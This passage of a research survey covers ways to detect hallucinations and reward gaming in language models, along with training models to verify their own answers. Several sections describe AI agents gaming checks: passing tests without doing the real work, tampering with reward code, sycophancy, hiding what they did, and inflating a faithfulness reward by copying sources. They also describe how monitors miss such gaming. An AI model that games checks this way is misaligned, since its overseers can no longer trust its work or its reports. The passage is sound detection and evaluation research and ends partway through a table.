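*RAGTruth* compares a prompted model with one fine-tuned on the dataset's human labels. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to judge whole answers, caught 97.9% of the faulty ones (recall), but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged were faulty (precision). Llama-2-13B, an older and smaller model, had 80.7% recall and 76.9% precision after fine-tuning. Its F1 was 78.7%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4-turbo.

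The fine-tuned model also helped filter answers. For each of 450 prompts, it chose between answers from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Choosing at random gave an answer with an unsupported claim 52.4% of the time, and choosing the answer with fewer flagged spans reduced this to 41.1%. Accepting only answers with no flagged spans reduced it to 19.3%, but left 122 prompts without an answer.

A checker that reasons in words can explain its verdict, unlike one that returns only a score, but the reasoning takes time and money. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, treat checking as a true-or-false question in a reading comprehension test. They prompt a large model with strategies people use in such tests, which takes over 80% fewer tokens than unguided reasoning. The results were competitive with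 more expensive methods on two benchmarks, and the best so far on one of them. They also fine-tuned small models to check claims and revise their own judgments. These models matched strong baselines while still giving reasons, so the gain is mainly in cost and explanation rather than accuracy.

### A span detector that learned to find nothing

A user who sees only a verdict on a whole answer can't tell which part to distrust. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained models on *RAGTruth* to reason about an answer and then list its unsupported spans. They first tested whether reasoning could help a model before this training. For Qwen2.5-7B, it made no difference on a single attempt, but with many attempts, the best one was much better with reasoning than without. The model could therefore detect unsupported spans well but rarely did, and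 reinforcement learning can help in such cases.

The detector was trained using GRPO. The reward is 1 if an answer has no faulty spans and the detector lists none, and the span F1 otherwise. Full reward is easier to earn on a clean answer, where the detector only has to list nothing, than on a faulty one, where it has to find the exact words. The invented example below has four attempts at a clean answer and four at a faulty one.

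| Answer | Detector's output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 1 | +1.00 |
| Clean | Nothing | 1 | +1.00 |
| Clean | Some span | 0 | −1.00 |
| Clean | Some span | 0 | −1.00 |
| Faulty | Nothing | 0 | −0.82 |
| Faulty | The wrong words | 0 | −0.82 |
| Faulty | A few of the right words | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Faulty | Most of the right words | 0.6 | +1.63 |

Of the eight attempts, those that list nothing have an average advantage of +0.39, and those that list something average −0.24. Training would push the detector toward listing nothing, even though that was the wrong response to the faulty answer. Su and colleagues found this bias in the advantages of the untrained model. During training, precision stayed fairly high while recall gradually fell, which they call reward hacking.

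Su and colleagues multiply the advantages for clean answers by 0.5, a method they call class-aware policy optimization. Lowering the reward for correctly listing nothing, say from 1 to 0.5, would not help, because GRPO would divide by a standard deviation half as large and arrive at the same advantages. In the example, scaling the advantages shrinks the two averages to +0.06 and −0.04, so training barely favours either kind of output.

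| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.0 | 71.2 | 42.2 |
| o3, prompted | 43.2 | 63.0 | 51.2 |
| 7B model, supervised training | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| 7B model, GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| 7B model, class-aware | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| 14B model, supervised training | 57.4 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| 14B model, class-aware | 61.3 | 56.1 | 58.3 |

The figures are averages over the three task types in *RAGTruth*. For the 7B model, switching from supervised training to GRPO helped more than adding the class-aware correction, although the correction produced nearly all of the improvement in recall. The benefit also varies by task. On question answering, the full method raised the 14B model's span F1 by only 0.9 points over supervised training.

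It's less clear that a trained 7B model is really better than GPT-5 at recognising unsupported claims. Training on *RAGTruth* also teaches the dataset's labelling conventions. For instance, *RAGTruth* counts it as a hallucination when an answer treats an empty field in the business data as "no", and a prompted model has to guess this or be told. GPT-5's low precision could mean that it flags too much or that it finds faults the annotators missed, and span F1 can't distinguish the two.

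### Expert-marked errors in long solutions

None of these datasets labels self-validating claims as a separate kind of fault. The nearest material is a long solution in which a model argues for its own answer, so that the answer has only as much support as the argument gives it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected such solutions and had experts mark the errors. There are five datasets:

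- Adversarial MedQA: 319 model-written solutions to medical questions.
- GPQA Diamond Plus: 396 correct and flawed solutions to difficult science questions, with the flawed ones written by experts.
- Modified TheoremQA: 190 step-by-step solutions in mathematics.
- Python650: 1,296 arguments for or against a proposed program.
- CELS: solutions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with expert labels on nearly 5,000 individual sentences.

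Models have two tasks, to judge whether a solution is correct or flawed and to identify the same error as the expert. The second task matters because a detector can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. One part of Python650 consists entirely of arguments that correctly state whether a program works but fail to identify what is actually wrong. The model under test has to explain each argument's mistake.

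Recchia and colleagues tested models up to o3 and Claude Opus 4. Performance varied enough that they suggest using models that do poorly on a dataset to judge more capable ones, imitating people who oversee an AI that knows more than they do. The grading relies partly on models. A Claude model decides whether the error a tested model describes is equivalent to the expert's. For the science and mathematics sets, the "expert baseline" for locating an error is the agreement between the people who wrote the solutions and o3, which had seen both the correct and the flawed versions. A good score on these sets also doesn't show whether a model would notice the same errors in its own text.

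### Collections of reward gaming

Reward gaming is harder to label than an unsupported claim because it often depends on a long series of actions (a trajectory) in which a model edits files, runs programs and talks to a user. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 programming trajectories, 249 of them benign. The paper divides gaming into 54 subcategories. The main groups are exploiting tests, submitting degraded solutions that still pass, misusing leaked information or tools, and manipulating the environment where the code runs.

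Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, including the user's messages and the tool results. Three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81%. The reviewers' agreement, measured on the same kind of scale as FEVER's, was 0.78 on whether gaming had occurred and 0.82 on its type.

GPT-5.2 had a "detection rate" of 45% when it judged one trajectory at a time, and 63%, the best result in the study, when it saw trajectories in groups and could compare them. The detection rate is a macro F1 (normally the average of the F1 for gamed trajectories and the F1 for benign ones), not the share of gamed trajectories the model found. On TRACE, a detector that never flags anything would score about 33% by this measure, and a coin toss about 50%. The low scores therefore suggest that models judging single trajectories mostly answered "benign". Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest case, with no false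 alarms and very low recall on trajectories it had written itself.

Deshpande and colleagues also read 34 trajectories per model to find out why detectors missed gaming. Detectors often passed a trajectory because the user had accepted the result or because the agent was open about what it was doing. They were much better at naming mechanical kinds of gaming, such as changing tests, than kinds that depend on what the user wanted. They also did worse when more of the trajectories in a group were gamed. This is a concern if a detector is used during training, because a policy that has learned to game its reward will produce many gamed trajectories at once.

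Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected runs from real environments instead of simulated ones. They took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and prompted the agent to look for ways to pass the check without solving the task. They confirmed that this was possible in 331 environments, and released 3,632 gamed runs and 2,352 legitimate ones by three models. The most common kind of gaming, found in 2,243 runs, was a solution that passes the tests but does no real work, like the function that always returns 103.

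They then measured how much a monitor depends on the agent's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored how suspicious each run looked, first with the full text, then with mentions of gaming edited out of the reasoning, and finally with only the actions and their results.

| What the judge saw of the gamed runs | AUC | Gamed runs caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning edited | 0.95 | 62% |
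| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

Without the reasoning, the number of gamed runs caught at a fixed rate of false alarms drops by almost half, which is more than the fall in AUC suggests. If 100 out of 10,000 runs are gamed, the judge catches 82 of them with the reasoning and 44 without, and it raises 495 false alarms in either case. Only 14% of its alarms are right with the reasoning, and 8% without.

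It is unclear how much of this drop comes from losing the reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues edited only the gamed runs and compared them with unedited legitimate ones, so the two groups also differed in format. The legitimate runs also came from agents that were not prompted to look for loopholes, so the judge may have partly detected the effect of that prompt.

### Whether a detector transfers to new sources

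Each of these collections has its own labels and format, so a good score on one says little about another. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, converted parts of eleven public datasets, 92,761 rows in all, to a common form with six categories of gaming:

- Output style gaming: padding or decorating an answer to suit a superficial measure.
- Sycophancy: agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right.
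- Evaluation gaming: passing an automatic check without a genuine solution.
- Environment exploitation: interfering with the system in which the check runs.
- Reward tampering: changing the code that computes the reward.
- Deception: hiding what was done or how a result came about.

Their main experiments use 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. One of these, School of Reward Hacks (Taylor et al., 2025), contains short writing and programming tasks whose prompts name a flawed measure of success. Most of the tasks come with one reply that games the measure and one honest attempt. Another, Countdown-Code, is based on an arithmetic game, and a model can earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by altering the check. A third, MALT, is from the AI evaluation organisation METR and contains long runs by agents on software and research tasks.

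Six inexpensive models were used as detectors without any training for the task, and their AUCs on the pooled examples ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. Pooling can inflate a detector's AUC, because the detector gets credit for ranking obvious gaming from one dataset above obviously honest work from another. The four strongest models with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets with long trajectories, than on the other datasets. Length may be the reason, but those two also differ from the others in their tasks and in how people checked the labels.

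These results are hard to reconcile with the low scores on TRACE in the original study. Qwen 3.5 Flash classified 80% of the MALT and TRACE examples correctly. Even if all its mistakes were on TRACE, it would still have been right on 64% of that set, although it is much cheaper than GPT-5.2. The two studies used different prompts and measures, which evidently affect the result as much as the choice of model.

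Quan and colleagues also tested the effect of reasoning text by removing it from both gamed and honest examples. On a sample of 800 examples, the AUC of Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.98 to 0.95, and that of GPT-5 Nano didn't change. On a larger set, the AUC of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.78 to 0.85. So reasoning text doesn't help every monitor, and it may make detection harder for a weak one.

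To test transfer, they fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on five of the six datasets and evaluated it on the sixth, holding out each dataset in turn.

| Dataset left out | Gaming was | Labels checked by | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Spontaneous | Fixed rule | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien's realistic reward hacks | Prompted | Nobody | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski's reward-hacking prompts | Prompted | Model | 0.977 | 0.982 |
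| MALT | Both | People | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | Prompted | People | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | Prompted | Model | 0.869 | 0.729 |

The average rose by 0.036, but most of the gain came from Jozdien's dataset, and training made the detector considerably worse on School of Reward Hacks. Its probabilities also became less trustworthy. Log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, rose from 0.55 to 1.37. This matters little if a person only reviews the most suspicious cases, but more if the probability is used as a training reward.

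Detectors trained on one format failed on the other. A detector trained on free-form examples scored 0.997 on new examples of that kind but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions about gaming, below the untrained model's 0.587. Training on the multiple-choice questions likewise led to poor results on free-form examples. Near-perfect scores on familiar sources may partly reflect recurring templates or wording, much like the negations in FEVER.

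Reinforcement learning may transfer better. Quan and colleagues used GRPO to train the same model to state a probability of gaming, and rewarded it for probabilities close to the label. When they left School of Reward Hacks out of training, the AUC on that dataset rose by 0.018 instead of falling. The gain came from a single run and was not statistically significant, so at most it justifies repeating the experiment.

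### Errors in the labels, staged examples and labels made by models

Even careful annotators disagree. The two *RAGTruth* annotators had a consistency rate of 91.8% for whole answers but only 78.8% for spans. FEVER's labels were also incomplete, and *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) had people annotate evidence that competing systems had found and the original dataset lacked. Labelling mistakes matter most when faults are rare. If 44 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and annotators catch all 44 but also mark 1% of the good answers as faulty, about 10 of the 54 "faulty" labels are wrong. A perfect detector would appear to miss about 18% of the faults.

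Many of the gamed examples are also staged, meaning that someone asked a model to game the task or to write a story in which an agent does so. Of the six datasets in the table, only Countdown-Code consists entirely of spontaneous gaming. Staging supplies enough examples, including rare kinds, but gaming that emerges in training may look different. For instance, an agent prompted to find loopholes may well mention them in its reasoning, whereas a policy that games its reward unprompted has no reason to. *RAGTruth* doesn't have this problem, since its models were prompted for ordinary answers and produced the faults without being told to.

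Models also supply many of the labels. According to *LUMINA* (2025), GPT-4o labelled HalluRAG, another set of answers based on sources, and people then verified the labels. Those labels apply to whole sentences, so *CORTEX* counts every word of a faulty sentence as faulty, including the true parts. In *Terminal Wrench*, a language model classified the runs, with some spot checks by people, and GPT-5.4 then acted as the detector. If both models miss the same kind of gaming, the detector's miss counts as a correct answer. *MiniCheck* is less exposed to this problem because people labelled its test claims, although GPT-4 helped to label its training data.

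## Tests and training of models as checkers of their own answers

The detectors in the previous section mostly judged text they had not written. A model that fails to flag an unsupported claim in its own answer may lack the knowledge to see the fault, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. The difference matters for training because reinforcement learning can strengthen a skill that a model sometimes shows, but has little to reward if the skill is absent.

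### False claims in defence of an answer

Early evidence of unused knowledge comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly always gave their answer in the first word, before any reasoning. Within a set the right answer never changes, so every wrong answer needs the same kind of false claim to back it up:

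- Prime numbers: the model has to say whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. It always is, so a model that says no has to make up factors.
- Senators: the model has to say whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college. None did, so a model that says yes has to name someone.
- Flights: the model sees a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and has to say whether they connect two of the cities. They never do, so a model that says yes has to make up a connection.

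In one case GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a new session, it correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9,677. When asked in separate sessions about false claims they had made to defend an answer, GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of its claims as false, GPT-4 87% and LLaMA2-70B-chat 94%. Zhang and colleagues call the effect hallucination snowballing and attribute it to models learning to continue a text consistently, even when it starts with a mistake.

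The percentages may overstate how well the models recognise false claims, because the follow-up questions were all about false claims and a model that habitually answered no would also do well. The problem also depends on the models answering before they explain. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models got every senator question right, and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But when GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning nearly always contained a claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

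### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error the same and changed only where it appears. A statement such as "1 + 1 is 3" is either part of the user's message, or the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The errors come from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake inserted into the solution, and 448 harder problems where a model had made the mistake itself. Tsui defines the blind spot as

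1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. Over 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This is a relative gap, not a failure rate. A model that recovers from 90% of the user's errors and 32% of its own has a blind spot of 64%.

| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's own reply | In its own reply, followed by "Wait" |
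|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The table gives average accuracy over the 14 models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot, so the models could evidently do much of the correcting but didn't start. Part of the blind spot may have little to do with whose error it is, because a user's message always calls for a new reply, whereas a model whose turn already contains an answer can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these two explanations, and so makes claims about a text's role in the conversation rather than its authorship.

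The blind spot probably comes from the training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in datasets used to fine-tune models. The typical example in ordinary datasets has none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical examples have 30 and 170. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%. The improvement appeared in mathematics even though almost none of the examples were mathematical.

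Newer models do better, though not uniformly. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. On the trivial questions, it corrected 99.7% of the user's errors and 42.7% of its own. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of the errors in its own reply with its reasoning mode off and 84% with it on. Testers can't write the start of the reply for most closed models, so this test is hard to run on the newest ones.

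All these figures are for planted errors. Tsui also took mistakes that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how much knowledge went unused, since the models may have missed the rest either because they lacked the knowledge or because they again failed to use it. The rate is still far below the 67% to 94% in the snowballing study, probably because checking one division is much easier than finding the bad step in a solution. A fresh look at the answer therefore seems to help small models only a little with real mistakes.

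### Judges that favour their own answers

Models can also make the opposite mistake and overrate their own text. In early tests of this self-preference, such as one on news summaries by Panickssery and colleagues in 2024, a model compared its own output with someone else's, and the testers counted how often it chose its own. But a model that writes better answers should choose them, so a high count doesn't prove bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore used tasks with known answers. Much of the strong models' self-preference was justified, but models still preferred some of their own wrong answers to right ones, particularly on questions they were bad at.

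A judge that can't answer a question may not be able to tell which answer is right, and will then sometimes pick its own by chance. To measure this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of beating a right one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Two smaller models gave their own wrong answers less credit than other models' wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated results from four earlier studies with this correction, only about half were still statistically significant. Some of the remaining self-preference was large, such as 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B on general instructions.

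The newest result is from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that practising physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. The measure of self-preference is

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

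The answer is the same in both terms, so its quality cancels out. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. GPT-5.6 Sol's win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, and the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

Claude Opus 5's effect of 0.97 is close to the largest it could have had, even though it looks moderate. The other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, and no answer can rank above 1. It is therefore unsafe to compare judges on this measure, but the finding that all eight effects are positive doesn't depend on such comparisons.

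Showing the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the 200 questions in that comparison. So the models don't seem to need to know that an answer is theirs to rank it higher. A simpler explanation is that a model writes the kind of answer that it also rates highly. Judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than outsiders did. This suggests that a sibling model is a poor independent judge, though the average includes each judge's own answer. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their comparison with physicians' judgments, so it is unknown whether a model or its seven critics are closer to the clinical truth. They also have no control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used, so some of the 1.22 places may reflect ordinary disagreement about hard questions.

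### Training on verdicts with known labels

If models have some ability to check their work but seldom use it, rewarding them for correct checks might help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tried this with mathematics problems and three Qwen2.5 models. Each training step works as follows:

1. The current model writes several answers to each problem.
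2. A program compares every answer with the reference answer and labels it correct or incorrect.
3. The program discards malformed answers, and problems on which every attempt failed. From the rest it draws a batch that covers many problems and has as many correct answers as incorrect ones.
4. The model sees a problem with one of these answers and gives a verdict. It earns the reward if the verdict matches the label, and GRPO updates it.

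Without the balance in the third step, a model late in training could earn most of the reward by approving every answer, since it gets most problems right.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same models in the usual way, with a reward for correct answers. They trained a third group of models by alternating between the two rewards. The figures below are percentages. The verdicts are on solutions by a different model, and the last three columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

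| Model size | Verdicts right, before training | After answer training | After verdict training | Problems solved, after answer training | After verdict training | After alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

Models rewarded only for verdicts solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote much less. The 7B model used 1,152 tokens per problem after verdict training, compared with 4,458 after answer training. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to check its work when something was wrong rather than as a routine. As evidence, they report that the verdict-trained model recovered more often than the others after GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions, a method similar to Tsui's.

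Their other main claim is that learning to answer doesn't teach a model to verify. That holds for the two smaller models but hardly for the largest, where answer training improved verdicts by 4.4 points and verdict training by 5.0. The 7B model also solved fewer problems on AIME 2025, a difficult competition set, after verdict training (11.7%) than after answer training (18.1%). Alternating between the two kinds of training raised this to 17.7%. Chen and colleagues didn't test larger models, so it isn't known whether the benefit of separate verdict training keeps shrinking with size.

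Even the best verifier in the table is wrong about three times in ten. If half of the answers are right and the verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong ones, about 30% of the answers it approves will be wrong.

The way a model checks its answer may matter as much as how often it checks. S²R, a 2025 method for teaching models to verify and revise their solutions, distinguishes two kinds of verification. In problem-solving verification, the model solves the problem again and compares the results. In confirmative verification, it starts from the answer and tests whether it fits the conditions of the problem. For the bridge, the first would mean recounting the days from 3 March to 14 June, and the second would mean adding 103 days to 3 March and checking that the result is 14 June. A model that wrongly counts both end dates could easily repeat the mistake when recounting and confirm its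 answer of 104. Adding 104 days to 3 March exposes the error, because the result is 15 June.

### Proofs and the honest self-score

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the same name that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A reference answer can't settle whether a proof is valid, so human experts first scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and give it a score s′. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score.

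This reward gives a verifier full marks for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if the faults it lists don't exist, so it can be rewarded for ungrounded claims. To fix this, the experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a second checker, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, those grades came from the meta-verifier, so the improvement has the same weakness as any result measured with the training reward.

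The model that writes the proofs, the generator, had a failing like the ones above. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the proof and the self-assessment together:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the reply has the required form. R_Y is s, which is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and R_meta is the grade for its written self-assessment. If that grade is 1, the rewards are:

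| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator never gains by claiming success when the verifier disagrees. It receives 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw, which is more than it gets for a bluff but much less than for a good proof, so it does best by finding and repairing faults before it finishes. But if the verifier misses a minor error, a generator that reports the error loses 0.12 (second row). The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only to the extent that the verifier is right.

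Human experts marked the finished model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the highest human score was 90. These results took a great deal of computation. The system started with 64 candidate proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and ran up to 16 rounds of revision. The results show that the whole system works on hard problems, but not how much the reward for self-assessment contributed. More direct evidence of that contribution is that the generator typically identified the real faults in the proofs it failed to complete.

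### What outside labels add, and how far they reach

All these methods train a model to judge its own work, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the model approves of it. In an earlier example, a model that gets half its answers right could raise its reward from 0.6 to 1.0 by approving everything. When the reward is for verdicts that match known labels, the same model gets 0.8, because it approves 90% of its right answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones. Approving everything would lower this to 0.5. This protection against leniency is lost if the labels also come from the model, as in methods that base the reward on its own votes or verdicts.

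*DeepSeekMath-V2* is a borderline case. In its last two rounds of training, models took over all the labelling of new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed the reported faults. The proof received the lowest score that enough of the confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed none of the faults. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figure. The generator starts each round as a copy of the verifier, so the two may well overlook the same errors. The expert marking of the competition proofs is the best reason to think that the labels stayed fairly accurate.

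After training, a model still judges new answers on its own, but someone can now measure how often its verdicts are right. That record gives a reason to trust its verdicts on problems like the tested ones, but doesn't automatically extend to other subjects. Chen and colleagues worked with mathematics and leave open whether the benefit would appear elsewhere. Tsui's fine-tuning shows that a habit of correction can carry over from other subjects to mathematics, which is encouraging, but a model also needs enough knowledge to recognize what to correct.

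Labels are also harder to obtain outside mathematics. Tests can label programs, but only as well as they cover the task. For a question about documents, a reference answer is often too coarse. In the bridge example, the reference would be "103 days", so an answer that gives this number and adds the sentence about the library would count as correct. Training on that label would teach the model to approve the unsupported sentence. To prevent this, someone has to label the individual claims against the passages, or a checker has to do so during training.

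## Experiments with rewards for agreeing with supplied sources

According to *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning for answers that cite their evidence began with the systems WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022). Much of the later work replaces human ratings with an automatic check of whether the sources support the answer.

The simplest reward of this kind is the faithfulness reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker such as *MiniCheck* accepts:

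R = (sentences with a support probability of at least 0.5) / (all sentences).

The evidence comes from outside the model, so the model can't raise R by stating that its own claims are true. But R doesn't measure whether the answer is correct or useful, and developers often add a separate reward for correctness.

### Support combined with correctness

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. They used GRPO with a reward in three parts:

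- Answer: 0.5 for each statement that contains a reference answer, word for word.
- Citation: a further 0.5 for each of those statements if the cited documents support it, and a deduction of 0.5 if they don't. A separate model judges the support.
- Refusal: up to 1 for giving a standard apology when the documents don't contain the answer, and 0.5 for not refusing when they do.

Training began with 300 answerable questions and the first two parts of the reward. The second stage used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and all three parts of the reward. Sim and colleagues measured the results with Trust-Score, the average of three scores for correct answers, justified refusals and accurate citations. The average gain was 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for models that don't.

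Some models got worse. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B fell from 58.2 to 55.5 on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. Llama 3.1 8B went from answering between 1% and 4% of questions to answering all of them, although on one test set the documents contained answers to only 207 of 1,000 questions. The first stage has no questions that the model should refuse to answer, so it may have removed the refusals that the second stage needed to reinforce.

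Trust-Score measures the same three behaviours as the reward, so it isn't an independent test. Another weakness is that statements containing no reference answer don't affect the reward. An answer that gives the 103 days with correct citations therefore gets the full point, with or without the library sentence.

Tamo and colleagues trained models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and to answer bar exam questions. The models had to explain each answer. A scoring model compared the explanation with each part of the evidence, subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of support, and kept the result furthest from zero. This grounding score counted twice as much as correctness in the reward, which also included a point for valid format.

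The results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, show the effect of each of the two main parts separately. Accuracy here is an F1 score for the model's three most likely diagnoses.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| Correctness and format | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Correctness, format and grounding | 54.5 | 77.0 |

The whole gain in accuracy came from the correctness reward. Adding the grounding reward improved grounding a lot but lowered accuracy by three points. With the full reward, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. In the legal test, Llama 3.1 8B's explanations were strongly supported for 67.6% of its correct answers after training, up from 32.8%. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, which is well within the margin of error for 173 questions.

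These grounding figures come from the scoring model used in training, so Tamo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different one. All five medical models still improved, but by less. The share of correct and well-supported diagnoses rose by 5 to 30 points, depending on the model, when measured with the original scorer, and by 1 to 16 points with the second. The share of diagnoses that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell by up to 13.4 points with the original scorer and by at most 1.8 with the second. Tamo and colleagues suggest that the second scorer is less sensitive because it lacks biomedical training. The models may also have learned to write answers that the original scorer overrates, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

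### Why copying pays

Neither Trust-Score nor the grounding score measures how much of an answer repeats the sources. Pham and colleagues found that a model can easily raise the faithfulness reward by repeating them. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and authored otherwise.

Suppose an answer has n sentences, n_c copied and n_a authored, and the checker accepts a share s_c of the copied ones and s_a of the authored ones. Then

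R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a) / n.

Writing ρ for the copied share n_c / n, so that n_a / n is 1 − ρ, gives

R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a).

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, and both acceptance rates stay fixed, R increases linearly with ρ.

The human labels in *RAGTruth* show how steep this line can be. Annotators found faults in 12.2% of the authored sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones, out of 131,087 in total. This makes s_a 0.878 and s_c 0.981, so R = 0.878 + 0.103ρ. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.7 raises R from 0.919 to 0.950 and lowers the share of unsupported sentences from 8.1% to 5.0%. All of this improvement comes from copying more, and the sentences that the model writes itself are as unreliable as before. To reach 0.950 without copying more, the model would have to cut the error rate of its own sentences from 12.2% to about 7%.

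People supplied these labels, so the gap isn't just a weakness of automatic checkers. The checker that Pham and colleagues used as a reward has the same gap, rejecting authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and dataset. The bias also affects filters. When they picked the highest-reward answer of eight from an untrained model, the chosen answers contained more copying for every model and dataset.

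Pham and colleagues accept that plain faithfulness rewards suit applications where users want verbatim quotations, and they cite a 2026 method by Long and colleagues that trains models to copy so that they hallucinate less. But a copied sentence is only as reliable as its source, and it doesn't show that the model can write its own supported sentences. A model needs that skill to combine two dates from separate passages into "103 days", for example.

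### What training on the faithfulness reward produced

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise R and tested it on ASQA, with five passages per question. The vacuous column in the table gives the share of supported authored sentences that the checker accepts even when it sees only the question. Exact match is the share of short reference answers that appear in the model's answer.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
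|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
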